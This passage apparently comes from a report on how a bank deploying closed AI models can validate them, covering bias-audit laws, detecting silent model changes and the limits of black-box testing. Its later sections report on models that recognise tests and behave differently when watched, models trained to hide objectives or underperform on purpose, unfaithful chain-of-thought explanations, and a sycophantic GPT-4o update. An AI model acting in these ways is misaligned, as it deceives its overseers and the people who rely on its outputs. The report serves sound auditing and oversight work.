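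A July 2024 circular letter from New York's Department of Financial Services requires insurers to document a three-step assessment of the systems they use in underwriting and pricing (Alston & Bird, 2024). Insurers first check whether a system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, they ask whether there is a legitimate and fair explanation. If there is one, they look for a less discriminatory alternative that would still meet their business need. According to *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger et al., 2024), the letter also covers data that act as a proxy for a protected characteristic, and the department can examine how insurers use these systems.

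An insurer can tell from outputs alone whether a bought model charges one group more. If it does, the insurer has to explain why, and may need to know which inputs drove the price. Finding an alternative is also harder when only the vendor can change the model. The insurer could compare several vendors' products, or stop sending the model a particular kind of data and test again.

### The New York City hiring law

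New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor can calculate these ratios from a list of applicants and results, even if the vendor keeps its model secret. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and continue to use the tool.

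Few employers have published audits or notices. *Null Compliance* (2024) checked 267 employers in the city and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. An employer without an audit is not necessarily breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. Most published audits showed ratios above 0.8. *Null Compliance* suggests that employers with worse results may have withheld them, since publishing an audit that shows bias could invite a lawsuit, and lawyers might consider it safer to break the audit law.

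The published audits have weaknesses too. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 of them and found that many were missing applicants' sex or race, which can hide a low ratio. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.9, and so do 18 of another 60 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 60 were women, the women's rate would be 63 out of 160, and the ratio would fall to 0.79. The researchers also criticised audits that used test data instead of real applicants' records, and audits that combined data in unclear ways.

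Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law was weak at first. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that its staff had found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has more money and staff, with algorithmic decisions among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

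Many of these failures have little to do with secret models. The city wrote a rule that auditors could meet by testing only outputs, but it let employers decide whether the rule applied to them and barely checked the results.

### Disparate impact in lending

Federal regulators have been moving away from outcome tests in lending. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended the harm. It is the legal theory that makes a gap between groups matter when nobody can show how a model produced it.

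On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in credit, does not provide for disparate impact liability. The rule takes effect on 21 July 2026, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

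Direct evidence of intent is hard to find in a closed model. A lender that rents one can see that it approves fewer women but cannot read its weights, and perhaps nobody intended the result. Lenders still have reason to keep testing. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) points out that disparate impact liability remains under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws. Lenders also still risk liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if they deliberately use a proxy for race or sex. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of that act.

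### Tasks with no known right answer

All of this testing depends on someone knowing the right answer, or at least who was selected. But much of what firms want from language models, such as the complaints software's draft replies, has no answer key. Deployers have some ways to test models on these tasks, although each gives weaker evidence than a labelled set.

Some errors come to light later. If a draft gives a wrong refund date, the customer may write back, and if the bank rejects a valid complaint, an ombudsman may overturn the decision. The bank can trace these cases to the original drafts, but it hears only from customers who persist. Ten repeat complaints could come from 20 bad replies or 200, depending on how many people gave up. Similarly, lenders learn whether borrowers repay only if the model approved them.

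Experts can also judge the work, and the bank should measure how well they agree. Suppose two lawyers each read the same 100 drafts and each rejects ten, but only five drafts are on both lists. They give the same verdict on 90 drafts, but two people who each rejected a tenth of the drafts at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is the agreement above chance as a share of the most possible above chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is too low to support fine distinctions between two products. Lawyers usually agree better on narrower questions, such as whether the refund date is correct, whether the reply answers every point the customer raised, and whether it mentions the right to go to the ombudsman. Such questions often have right answers, and together they cover much of what could go wrong in a reply.

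A second company's model can help the bank decide which messages the lawyers should read. If the two models disagree on 200 messages out of 10,000, the lawyers can start with those. They also need to read a random sample of the messages on which the models agree, since both models may make the same mistake.

These methods can shrink the part of a task that nobody can grade, but they usually don't eliminate it. If the lawyers still disagree about one draft in twenty after agreeing on narrower questions, a better test won't settle whether those drafts are good enough to send. The bank can have a person decide on each one or accept whatever the software writes.

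## How can a deployer tell that the model has changed?

A test result describes the software on the day of the test, and much of what could change afterwards is not visible to the bank.

### What can change behind the same name

The software company's code asks for a model by name. The name can stay the same while any of these change:

- **Weights.** The provider may train the model further, for instance to block a new way around its safety rules.
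- **Numerical compression, or quantization.** A provider can store the weights with fewer digits, so that the model needs less hardware. The answers shift slightly.
- **System instructions, or standing prompts.** Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, recount three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.
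- **Safety filters.** A stricter filter might start to block abusive complaints that the model used to read.
- **Routing.** The provider may send some requests to a smaller model at busy times.
- **Serving software and hardware.** The same weights can give different answers on different chips, or because of a bug.

Some changes are deliberate and public. Anthropic's *Release notes* state that text from several models already on sale has carried a watermark on some platforms since 3 November 2026. Watermarks usually bias the choice of tokens in a pattern that software can detect later, so the text may differ slightly from what customers tested.

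### Two incidents from 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive plans. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and that night it changed the system instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

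OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why no test stopped the update. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released it. OpenAI did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

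The update was for the ChatGPT app, so it would have reached bank staff who drafted replies there, but it should not have reached software that used a fixed version through the API. The staff's drafts might have included a sycophantic admission that the bank had treated a customer disgracefully when the file showed otherwise.

Anthropic's trouble that summer was different, because a fixed version gave no protection. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its Claude models:

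- From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also reports.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
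- A code change at about the same time exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. It sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic finished rolling out the fixes on 18 September. Its own evaluations had missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), says detailed user reports helped find the bugs.

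The bank would have had little chance of noticing the fault in early August. It gets about 2,700 messages a day, so a 0.8% fault would have affected around 22, and on most days no more than one of those would have been a complaint. If the bank had used the model through Amazon's cloud service, where the routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, the fault would have affected about five of its messages a day at the peak.

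### What a pinned version promises

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the model behind each ID stays constant for as long as the ID exists. This promise does not cover the systems around the model, where the 2025 faults occurred. It also excludes aliases, the convenience names that Anthropic's API accepts for some earlier models. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, fixed IDs have carried no date, so the bank cannot tell from a name alone whether it is fixed, and has to ask the software company.

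OpenAI also offers dated versions. According to Apidog's copy of its API reference, OpenAI does not consider it a breaking change if two dated versions respond differently to the same prompt, and it recommends that customers pin a version and run their own evaluations.

Every pinned version eventually disappears. The current terms are:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models |
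| Exceptions | Safety or compliance concerns | Amazon and Google set their own dates on the platforms they run |
| Who gets an email | Affected customers | Customers using the model on Anthropic's own API |
| After the date | Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity | Requests fail |
| Recent case | GPT-4o: notice 14 October 2026, shutdown 14 January 2027 | Claude Opus 4.5: notice 23 November 2026, retirement 22 January 2027 |

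The GPT-4o dates are only three months apart, so a deployer should plan around the date that OpenAI lists for its model rather than the general rule. Anthropic has shortened its notice period, which was at least six months in the August 2025 version of *Model Deprecations*. But the current version gives an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release, which is more useful for planning than the 60 days' notice.

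The date a model changes can also depend on which company hosts it. Microsoft planned to retire standard GPT-4o deployments on its Azure cloud on 31 March 2026 and to start upgrading customers automatically on 9 March, according to Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. OpenAI is keeping the model in its own API until January 2027. A bank whose vendor used Azure could therefore have had a new model three weeks before the retirement date, and ten months before a competitor whose vendor used OpenAI directly.

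These notices go to the account holder, so the bank's contract should make the software company pass them on within a few days.

### Comparing two sets of answers

The bank or the software company can look for unannounced changes by comparing the model's current answers with its earlier ones. They have to compare two collections of answers, because a language model rarely writes the same draft twice and a single changed answer means little.

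Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method for this that needs only the text of the answers. Applied to the complaints software, it would work like this:

1. Choose 25 old customer messages and fix the prompts and settings.
2. On the day of validation in March, send each message ten times and keep the 250 answers.
3. In September, do the same again.
4. Take pairs of answers to the same message and count the positions at which both have the same token. Average this count for pairs within March (*M*), pairs within September (*S*) and pairs with one answer from each month (*A*).
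5. Compute the distance *M* + *S* − 2*A*. If the model has not changed, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero.
6. Shuffle all 500 answers into two random piles, compute the distance again, and repeat this 1,000 times.

Suppose *M* is 12 tokens out of 50, *S* is 14 and *A* is 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. If only four of the 1,000 shuffles produce a distance of 6 or more, a distance that large would rarely occur by chance (*p* = 0.004), and the bank can conclude that something changed. At the usual 5% threshold, a bank running the test weekly would get two or three false alarms a year. A 1% threshold would cut that to about one every two years.

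In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test detected compression and watermarking a median of 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then used it on 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one company's service for one model) for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run the originals for comparison. Eleven of the 31 endpoints gave answers that differed from the originals' answers, and some differed as much as a different model's would have. Each audit cost less than $1.

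With a closed model, the bank has no original to compare against. It can detect changes since March by comparing new answers with the ones it got then. But if the provider was already serving a compressed copy in March, this test will not show it.

The test also shows only that answers differ, which doesn't mean they are worse. In Gao and colleagues' data on a coding benchmark, the distance between two sets of answers was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy (*R*² of 0.39). If the bank's drafts became shorter and better, the test would still flag a change.

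### When only some requests change

Comparisons of text are much weaker when only part of the traffic changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a compressed copy of it. When the copy wrote a fifth of the answers, a text comparison test did no better than chance. Classifiers trained to tell the two models' text apart were right only about half the time. The fault at Anthropic affected at most 16% of requests, so a test of this size could easily have missed it, though corrupted answers may be easier to spot than those of a slightly compressed model.

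Cai and colleagues also consider a dishonest provider, which could recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. This is one reason to test with the bank's own old messages, which look like the rest of its traffic.

Newer methods try to distinguish a swapped model from a change in settings. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flagged 78% of swaps to a different model and only 8% of small changes in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. It also flagged 61% of cases in which the same model had been told to reason for more or less time. A bank might well want to know about those changes too, since the amount of reasoning can affect how well the model handles a difficult complaint. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses partial substitution and accounts for the decoding settings that providers choose,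 usually without documenting them. The auditor needs the model's weights, so the method doesn't work for closed models.

For closed models, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to identify the model from the summaries of its reasoning that some services show to users. This work matters most for a deployer whose vendor buys access through a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave answers that could be distinguished from those of OpenAI's own models. It warns that passing the test does not certify that a reseller is serving the real model.

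### Watching the token probabilities

Detection is far cheaper where an API returns token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers average them over many requests and use the same shuffling procedure to check whether the averages have changed. In experiments on open models, the method could detect a single step of extra training. Hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

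Over more than four months in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes. None affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 affected open models run by hosting companies. The changes are only suspected because nobody outside the providers knows what happened. The researchers asked four companies. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, although one of them, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly.

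Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through a popular gateway returned token probabilities, and Anthropic's API did not offer them when Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025. A provider can also withdraw or restrict the feature. Since September 2025, OpenAI has required at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reach them through that gateway, which makes the check more expensive. A change in the first token's probabilities could come from new weights or a new batch of chips, so the method works best for helping the bank decide when to run a more expensive test.

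### Finding out whether the answers got worse

To learn whether quality fell, people have to grade answers from both versions, and small declines take many grades to detect. Suppose 2% of the old version's draft replies contain a serious error, and the bank wants to notice if the new version's rate is 3%. The number of graded drafts it needs from each version is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

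Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 2% to 3%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 drafts per version. The bank needs far more than the 300 cases with no failures that can rule out a 1% error rate, because it is now looking for a small difference between two rates above zero. A rise from 2% to 4% would take about 1,100 drafts per version, and a rise to 2.5% nearly 14,000.

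The bank can need fewer messages if it runs both versions on the same ones. Suppose the versions' mistakes overlap, so that both fail on 1.5% of messages, only the old one on 0.5%, and only the new one on 1.5%. The error rates are still 2% and 3%, but about 1,600 messages would now be enough, because the messages that both versions get wrong cancel out.

The saving is larger still for the complaint flags. When the two versions agree on a message, they are either both right or both wrong, so that message doesn't help the bank judge which version is better. The bank can run 100,000 old messages through both and have its lawyers read only those on which the flags differ. It should finish this before the old version is retired, while it can still run both.

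### Proof of which model ran

Statistical tests guess at a model's identity from its answers. Two other approaches could establish it directly, if the provider cooperates.

One method is a zero-knowledge proof. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the answer came from running those weights on the customer's message. The customer can check the proof quickly, but producing it is slow. Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. At five minutes per message, the bank's million messages a year would need about nine and a half years of computing on one machine.

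The other approach uses attested hardware. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's operator cannot alter, then sign a statement of which code and weights they loaded. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip with and without this protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protection reduced the amount of text produced per second by about 3% and increased the time to the first token by 16%. The slowdown is therefore small enough for ordinary use. The customer has to trust the chip maker, and the provider has to offer the service and publish a fingerprint of its weights. A provider could do this for a closed model, because a fingerprint doesn't reveal the weights. The bank could record the fingerprint in March and check in September that it hadn't changed.

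Either method would confirm only which model was used. If the right model wrote a draft with the wrong refund date, the proof would still be valid. Checking the fingerprint of the weights would not have revealed Anthropic's compiler bug, because the bug was in the code that ran the weights. An attestation that covered the code might have shown that the code changed in late August, but not that the change was harmful, since good updates also change the code.

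### When to validate again

The bank cannot repeat its full validation after every small change, so it needs to decide in advance what each event should trigger:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of the same one | Full validation, with both versions running side by side |
| The software company changes its prompts, filters or settings | Run the whole labelled test set again |
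| The provider or cloud company announces a change in how it runs the model | Compare two sets of answers, and grade a sample if they differ |
| An alarm with no announcement | Ask the software company for an explanation, and grade recent answers without waiting for it |
| Staff overrides or repeat complaints increase | Grade recent messages, then run the original test set again |

The last row needs both steps because the customers' messages may have changed rather than the model. If the software scores as well as before on the March messages but badly on recent ones, customers are probably writing about something new. If it now does worse on the March messages too, the software has changed.

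Changes to a model's settings are easy to overlook. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the API version it released in October 2026, and its newer models already rejected unusual values. A vendor that used a low temperature to keep answers consistent will need another method when it moves to a newer model, and the bank should treat that as a change in the product.

### When the old version retires first

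Sixty days' notice can be too short. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Opus 4.5. If the software company took two weeks to choose a successor and rewrite its prompts, the bank would then have until 22 January, including the Christmas period, to validate the new product. Sudden withdrawals for safety or legal reasons may leave no time.

The software company may be able to keep using the old version for a while. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and a cloud company with its own shutdown schedule may run the old version for longer, though moving there is itself a change to test. If neither option works, the bank can use the new version under tighter limits until validation ends. Staff might read every draft before it goes out, and a daily sample of the messages that the software did not flag. The April 2026 guidance on model risk allows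 this kind of early use in urgent cases for the models it covers. The bank could also switch to a second model that it has already validated, or go back to sorting by hand. At 30 seconds a message, sorting 2,700 messages a day would take about 23 hours, or three people's time.

The easiest remedy is to start testing earlier. Anthropic publishes, long in advance, the earliest date it might retire each model, and a replacement is often available months before the old version is retired. A bank that keeps its labelled messages up to date can test each new version on them as soon as it is released, so most of the work is done before the retirement notice arrives.

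## What stays hidden without access to the weights?

Even if the model behind the complaints software never changes, it may behave in ways that the bank's tests did not reveal. The argument has three steps:

1. A test covers only some of the messages that the model could receive. The bank might try 3,000 complaints, but customers can word a complaint in an unlimited number of ways.
2. The results do not settle what the model does with any other message. Two models could give identical answers to all 3,000 complaints and different answers to the next one.
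3. To get from the messages it tested to the ones it will receive, the bank has to assume that they are alike. If they are, a random sample shows roughly how often the software fails. If they are not, the sample shows very little.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a software test can establish that a program meets its specification only for the code paths it ran, a limit software engineers have long known. The paper adds that if a model adapts to the setting in which people test it, even an exhaustive test in that setting can fail to distinguish two models that behave alike there and differently elsewhere.

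### Faults that appear only in rare conditions

Suppose the complaints software misses every complaint that an executor sends on behalf of a customer who has died, and one complaint in 5,000 comes from an executor. The bank tests 3,000 complaints. The chance that none of them comes from an executor is (1 − 1/5,000)^3,000, or about 55%, so the bank will probably see no misses and put the upper bound on the miss rate at 0.1%. That bound is correct, since the software misses only six of the 30,000 complaints the bank receives each year. Then the bank buys a business that manages dead people's estates, and executors start to send one complaint in twenty. If the total number of complaints stays the same, the software now misses 1,500 a year.

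*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a general version of this. If a tester runs *m* tests and a fraction *ε* of them meet the condition that triggers the fault, the tester can expect to see the fault *mε* times, which is 0.6 here. When that number is low, no method that uses only inputs and outputs can reliably estimate the harm in real use, where the condition may be common. To expect even three executor complaints, the bank would need a random sample of 15,000 complaints, and its lawyers would have to read about 500,000 messages to find them.

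A validator who suspects the problem can write twenty executor complaints in an afternoon, so the limit matters mainly for faults that nobody thought to look for. The paper also shows that someone could deliberately hide a behaviour so well that no practical outside test would find it.

This limit becomes more serious as the possible harm grows. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which criticises a safety argument from Google DeepMind, notes that builders of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. No known method can show this through black-box testing alone. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take 3 billion tests without a failure, or 3,000 years of the bank's messages, though complaints software does not need to be nearly that reliable.

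### Tests that a model can recognise

A test result is also a poor guide if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could sort 746 records of conversations and coding sessions into tests (413) and real use (333). The models' AUC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. In each family of closed models, the newest one did best. The experiment did not examine whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

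*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

Reading a model's output reveals its awareness of being tested only when the model mentions it. The UK AI Security Institute compared two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The newer model identified tests far more often when testers asked after a session, but it brought the subject up unprompted far less often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) recounts this comparison and examines whether interpretability methods can detect unspoken awareness. These methods try to translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, into concepts that people understand. They did not consistently beat chance, even in a simplified setting built for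 the purpose.

Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the activations linked to awareness and the model's behaviour on safety tests changed. Someone with the weights can therefore rerun a test with that awareness reduced and compare the results, which an API does not allow.

The problem is smaller for the bank's own test, which uses old customer messages that look much like ordinary traffic, than for anything the bank accepts from the provider without checking. If the provider reports that its model rarely reveals confidential information, that figure probably comes from tests that the model might distinguish from ordinary use.

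### Where the training data came from

The bank may want to know whether the model's developers trained it on copyrighted books or leaked personal data, or used very little Spanish text. It could not find this out from the weights, because they contain no list of the training data. If a model recites a long passage from a book, its developers probably trained it on that book, but a failure to recite the passage is only weak evidence that they didn't.

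The hidden information is in the data and the development records. Casper and colleagues give the example of researchers who, because they could examine widely used datasets, found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. Development records show who supplied the human judgements that shaped the model. If those people were unrepresentative, an auditor knows which biases to test for.

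Without such records, the bank can measure how many Spanish complaints the software misses but has little basis for predicting whether the next version will do better.

### The reasons for one refusal

Some laws require a firm to explain individual decisions, and a test that measures averages cannot do that. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice of the principal reasons, under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, which implements them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) quotes the official commentary on credit scoring systems, under which the reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored" and may not omit any principal reason. The paper connects this to the law's purpose of preventing discrimination. If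 a lender could give any plausible reason, it could cite an applicant's debts when the real reason was race.

The bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to credit decisions based on complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders that use AI and pick their reasons from the bureau's sample forms. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, as the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. The duty remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, but the bureau's guidance that a complicated model is no excuse is no longer in effect.

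Suppose a lender uses a closed language model to decide which loan applications to refuse. The easiest way to fill in the refusal notice is to ask the model why it refused. Many models also write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and that text looks like a record of the decision.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, review the evidence that it often isn't. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues (2025) slipped a suggested answer into questions. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Tests of this kind may overstate the problem, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. They sort the failures partly by how someone could detect them:

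| How the explanation fails | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out something in the input that drove the answer | Given the hint "the answer is 4", a model invents arithmetic that ends in 4 | Change the input and run the model again |
| It contains a mistake that the model corrects without mentioning it | A model works out one side of a triangle as 16, then uses the right value, 13 | Read the steps closely |
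| It leaves out a shortcut that the model used | A model adds 36 and 59 partly by recalling sums of similar size, then reports carrying the one | Examine the model's internals |

In the last row's example, an outsider who reads the model's explanation would find nothing wrong, because the explanation is coherent. Researchers found the addition shortcut only because they could trace the model's activations.

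Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, show what the first row could mean for borrowers. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused and gave each one twice to four small open models. The applicant's income, debts and loan stayed the same, while the neighbourhood's share of residents from minority groups changed. Its income relative to the surrounding area also changed, but the researchers kept it similar. One model refused 54.7% of applications from mainly Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, but 34.0% of the same applications when the details described a mainly white neighbourhood.

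The models had to choose reasons from nine standard codes, such as debt-to-income ratio and credit history. None of the codes names the neighbourhood, so an applicant refused a loan because of it would have received a notice about something else. A model that chose credit history would have cited information that was not in the application. One of the four models refused the two versions of the application at almost the same rate, yet gave significantly more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version in 12 of 15 comparisons. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably help.

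These models are far smaller than the ones leading providers sell, and the researchers put the minority share directly in the prompt. A lender could leave that figure out, but a street address might convey much the same information.

Agarwal and colleagues found all this from inputs and outputs. A lender can test a decision on one applicant the same way. If the model's stated reason for a refusal is a high debt ratio, the lender can lower the ratio and run the application again. If the result is still a refusal, debt was not the deciding factor.

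*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of check. An AI agent edits the prompt, collects 30 answers to each version and compares them. In one case, a model misdescribed a short computer program in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30, so the names had misled the model. Each investigation cost about $1 to $2, so a lender that refuses 20,000 applications a year could check every refusal for about $20,000 to $40,000.

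The check can miss causes that overlap. Suppose an applicant has high debts and a short work history, and either one alone would lead the model to refuse the loan. Changing one at a time doesn't change the answer, so the lender would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. Changing both at once would reveal the overlap, but an application with 20 facts has 190 pairs and over a million possible combinations.

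*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, finds that models' explanations of their answers do, on average, help others predict what the models will do in related cases. It rates about 7% of leading models' explanations as highly misleading, against about 15% for two very small models. If the 7% rate held in lending, the lender with 20,000 refusals would send about 1,400 highly misleading notices a year without knowing which ones.

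A safer arrangement is to make the decision with a conventional scoring model, identify the factors that lowered the score, and use the language model only to put them into words. Someone still has to check the text. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that a fluent but unfounded rationale for a credit decision can be more persuasive than the correct one.

### What auditors find with and without the weights

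Casper and colleagues made the fullest case for deeper access in January 2024, when outside auditors of leading models generally had only black-box access and some documents. Access to gradients allows a more systematic search for failures, and Casper and colleagues also expected interpretability to reveal what a model knows. Their example was a model that might pander to users' politics. Testing can find cases of pandering but cannot show that there are none. If nobody could tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be much stronger evidence that the model could not pander in this way.

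The best-known test of such claims is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores in ways its developers had not intended, and to hide that objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

People cannot play the game again once they know the answer, and four teams are too few to show which tools matter. Researchers therefore had AI agents repeat it, as Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck with an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The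 interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to success, and customers of a closed model have neither. The researchers developed and tested the agents on the same game, so the success rates may be too high.

Later experiments are less favourable to interpretability. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit to these. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if one was right:

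- With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.
- With the three best black-box tools, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts, it succeeded between 51.6% and 58.0% of the time.
- Tools that read or altered the model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on one set of models that were easy to audit. On the hardest models they made it slightly worse.
- One tool altered activations to make the model more honest, and success fell to 22.3%. Models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

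Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that black-box techniques were better than interpretability tools at uncovering knowledge that a model concealed, though both helped. However, their definition of black-box access includes some control over the conversation format that a standard API does not offer, so a bank with an ordinary API account might do less well.

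Sheshadri and colleagues mention an auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

Whether an auditing tool works may depend on the fault. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted biases in medical models, such as a tendency to choose low doses for Asian patients. Auditors with only black-box access did much better when the models' written reasoning mentioned the patient's race, sex or age as a factor (a correlation of 0.79). Interpretability tools helped auditors find the racial bias, but one made the age bias harder to find.

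Researchers planted the faults in all these experiments, and planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues instead studied unplanned behaviour by having an AI agent predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's answer. Giving the agent any of three interpretability tools did not improve its predictions. The tools usually showed the relevant concepts, but one of them explicitly linked cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the answer.

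*Pando* (2026) uses a setting close to lending, in which a model answers yes or no to a case with ten named fields, following a rule the researchers trained into it. The paper argues that methods that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to cope with a real audit.

Later work has confirmed and formally proved what Casper and colleagues wrote about the limits of finite testing. Their warning about models' own explanations has mostly held up, and the auditing game supports their case for access to training data. Their hopes for interpretability look premature. The difficulty of detecting unspoken evaluation awareness matters for their example about politics, because a method that often fails to detect something cannot show that it is absent. None of these experiments tested their claim that gradients make it easier to search for failures.

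### Would a deployer gain much from the weights?

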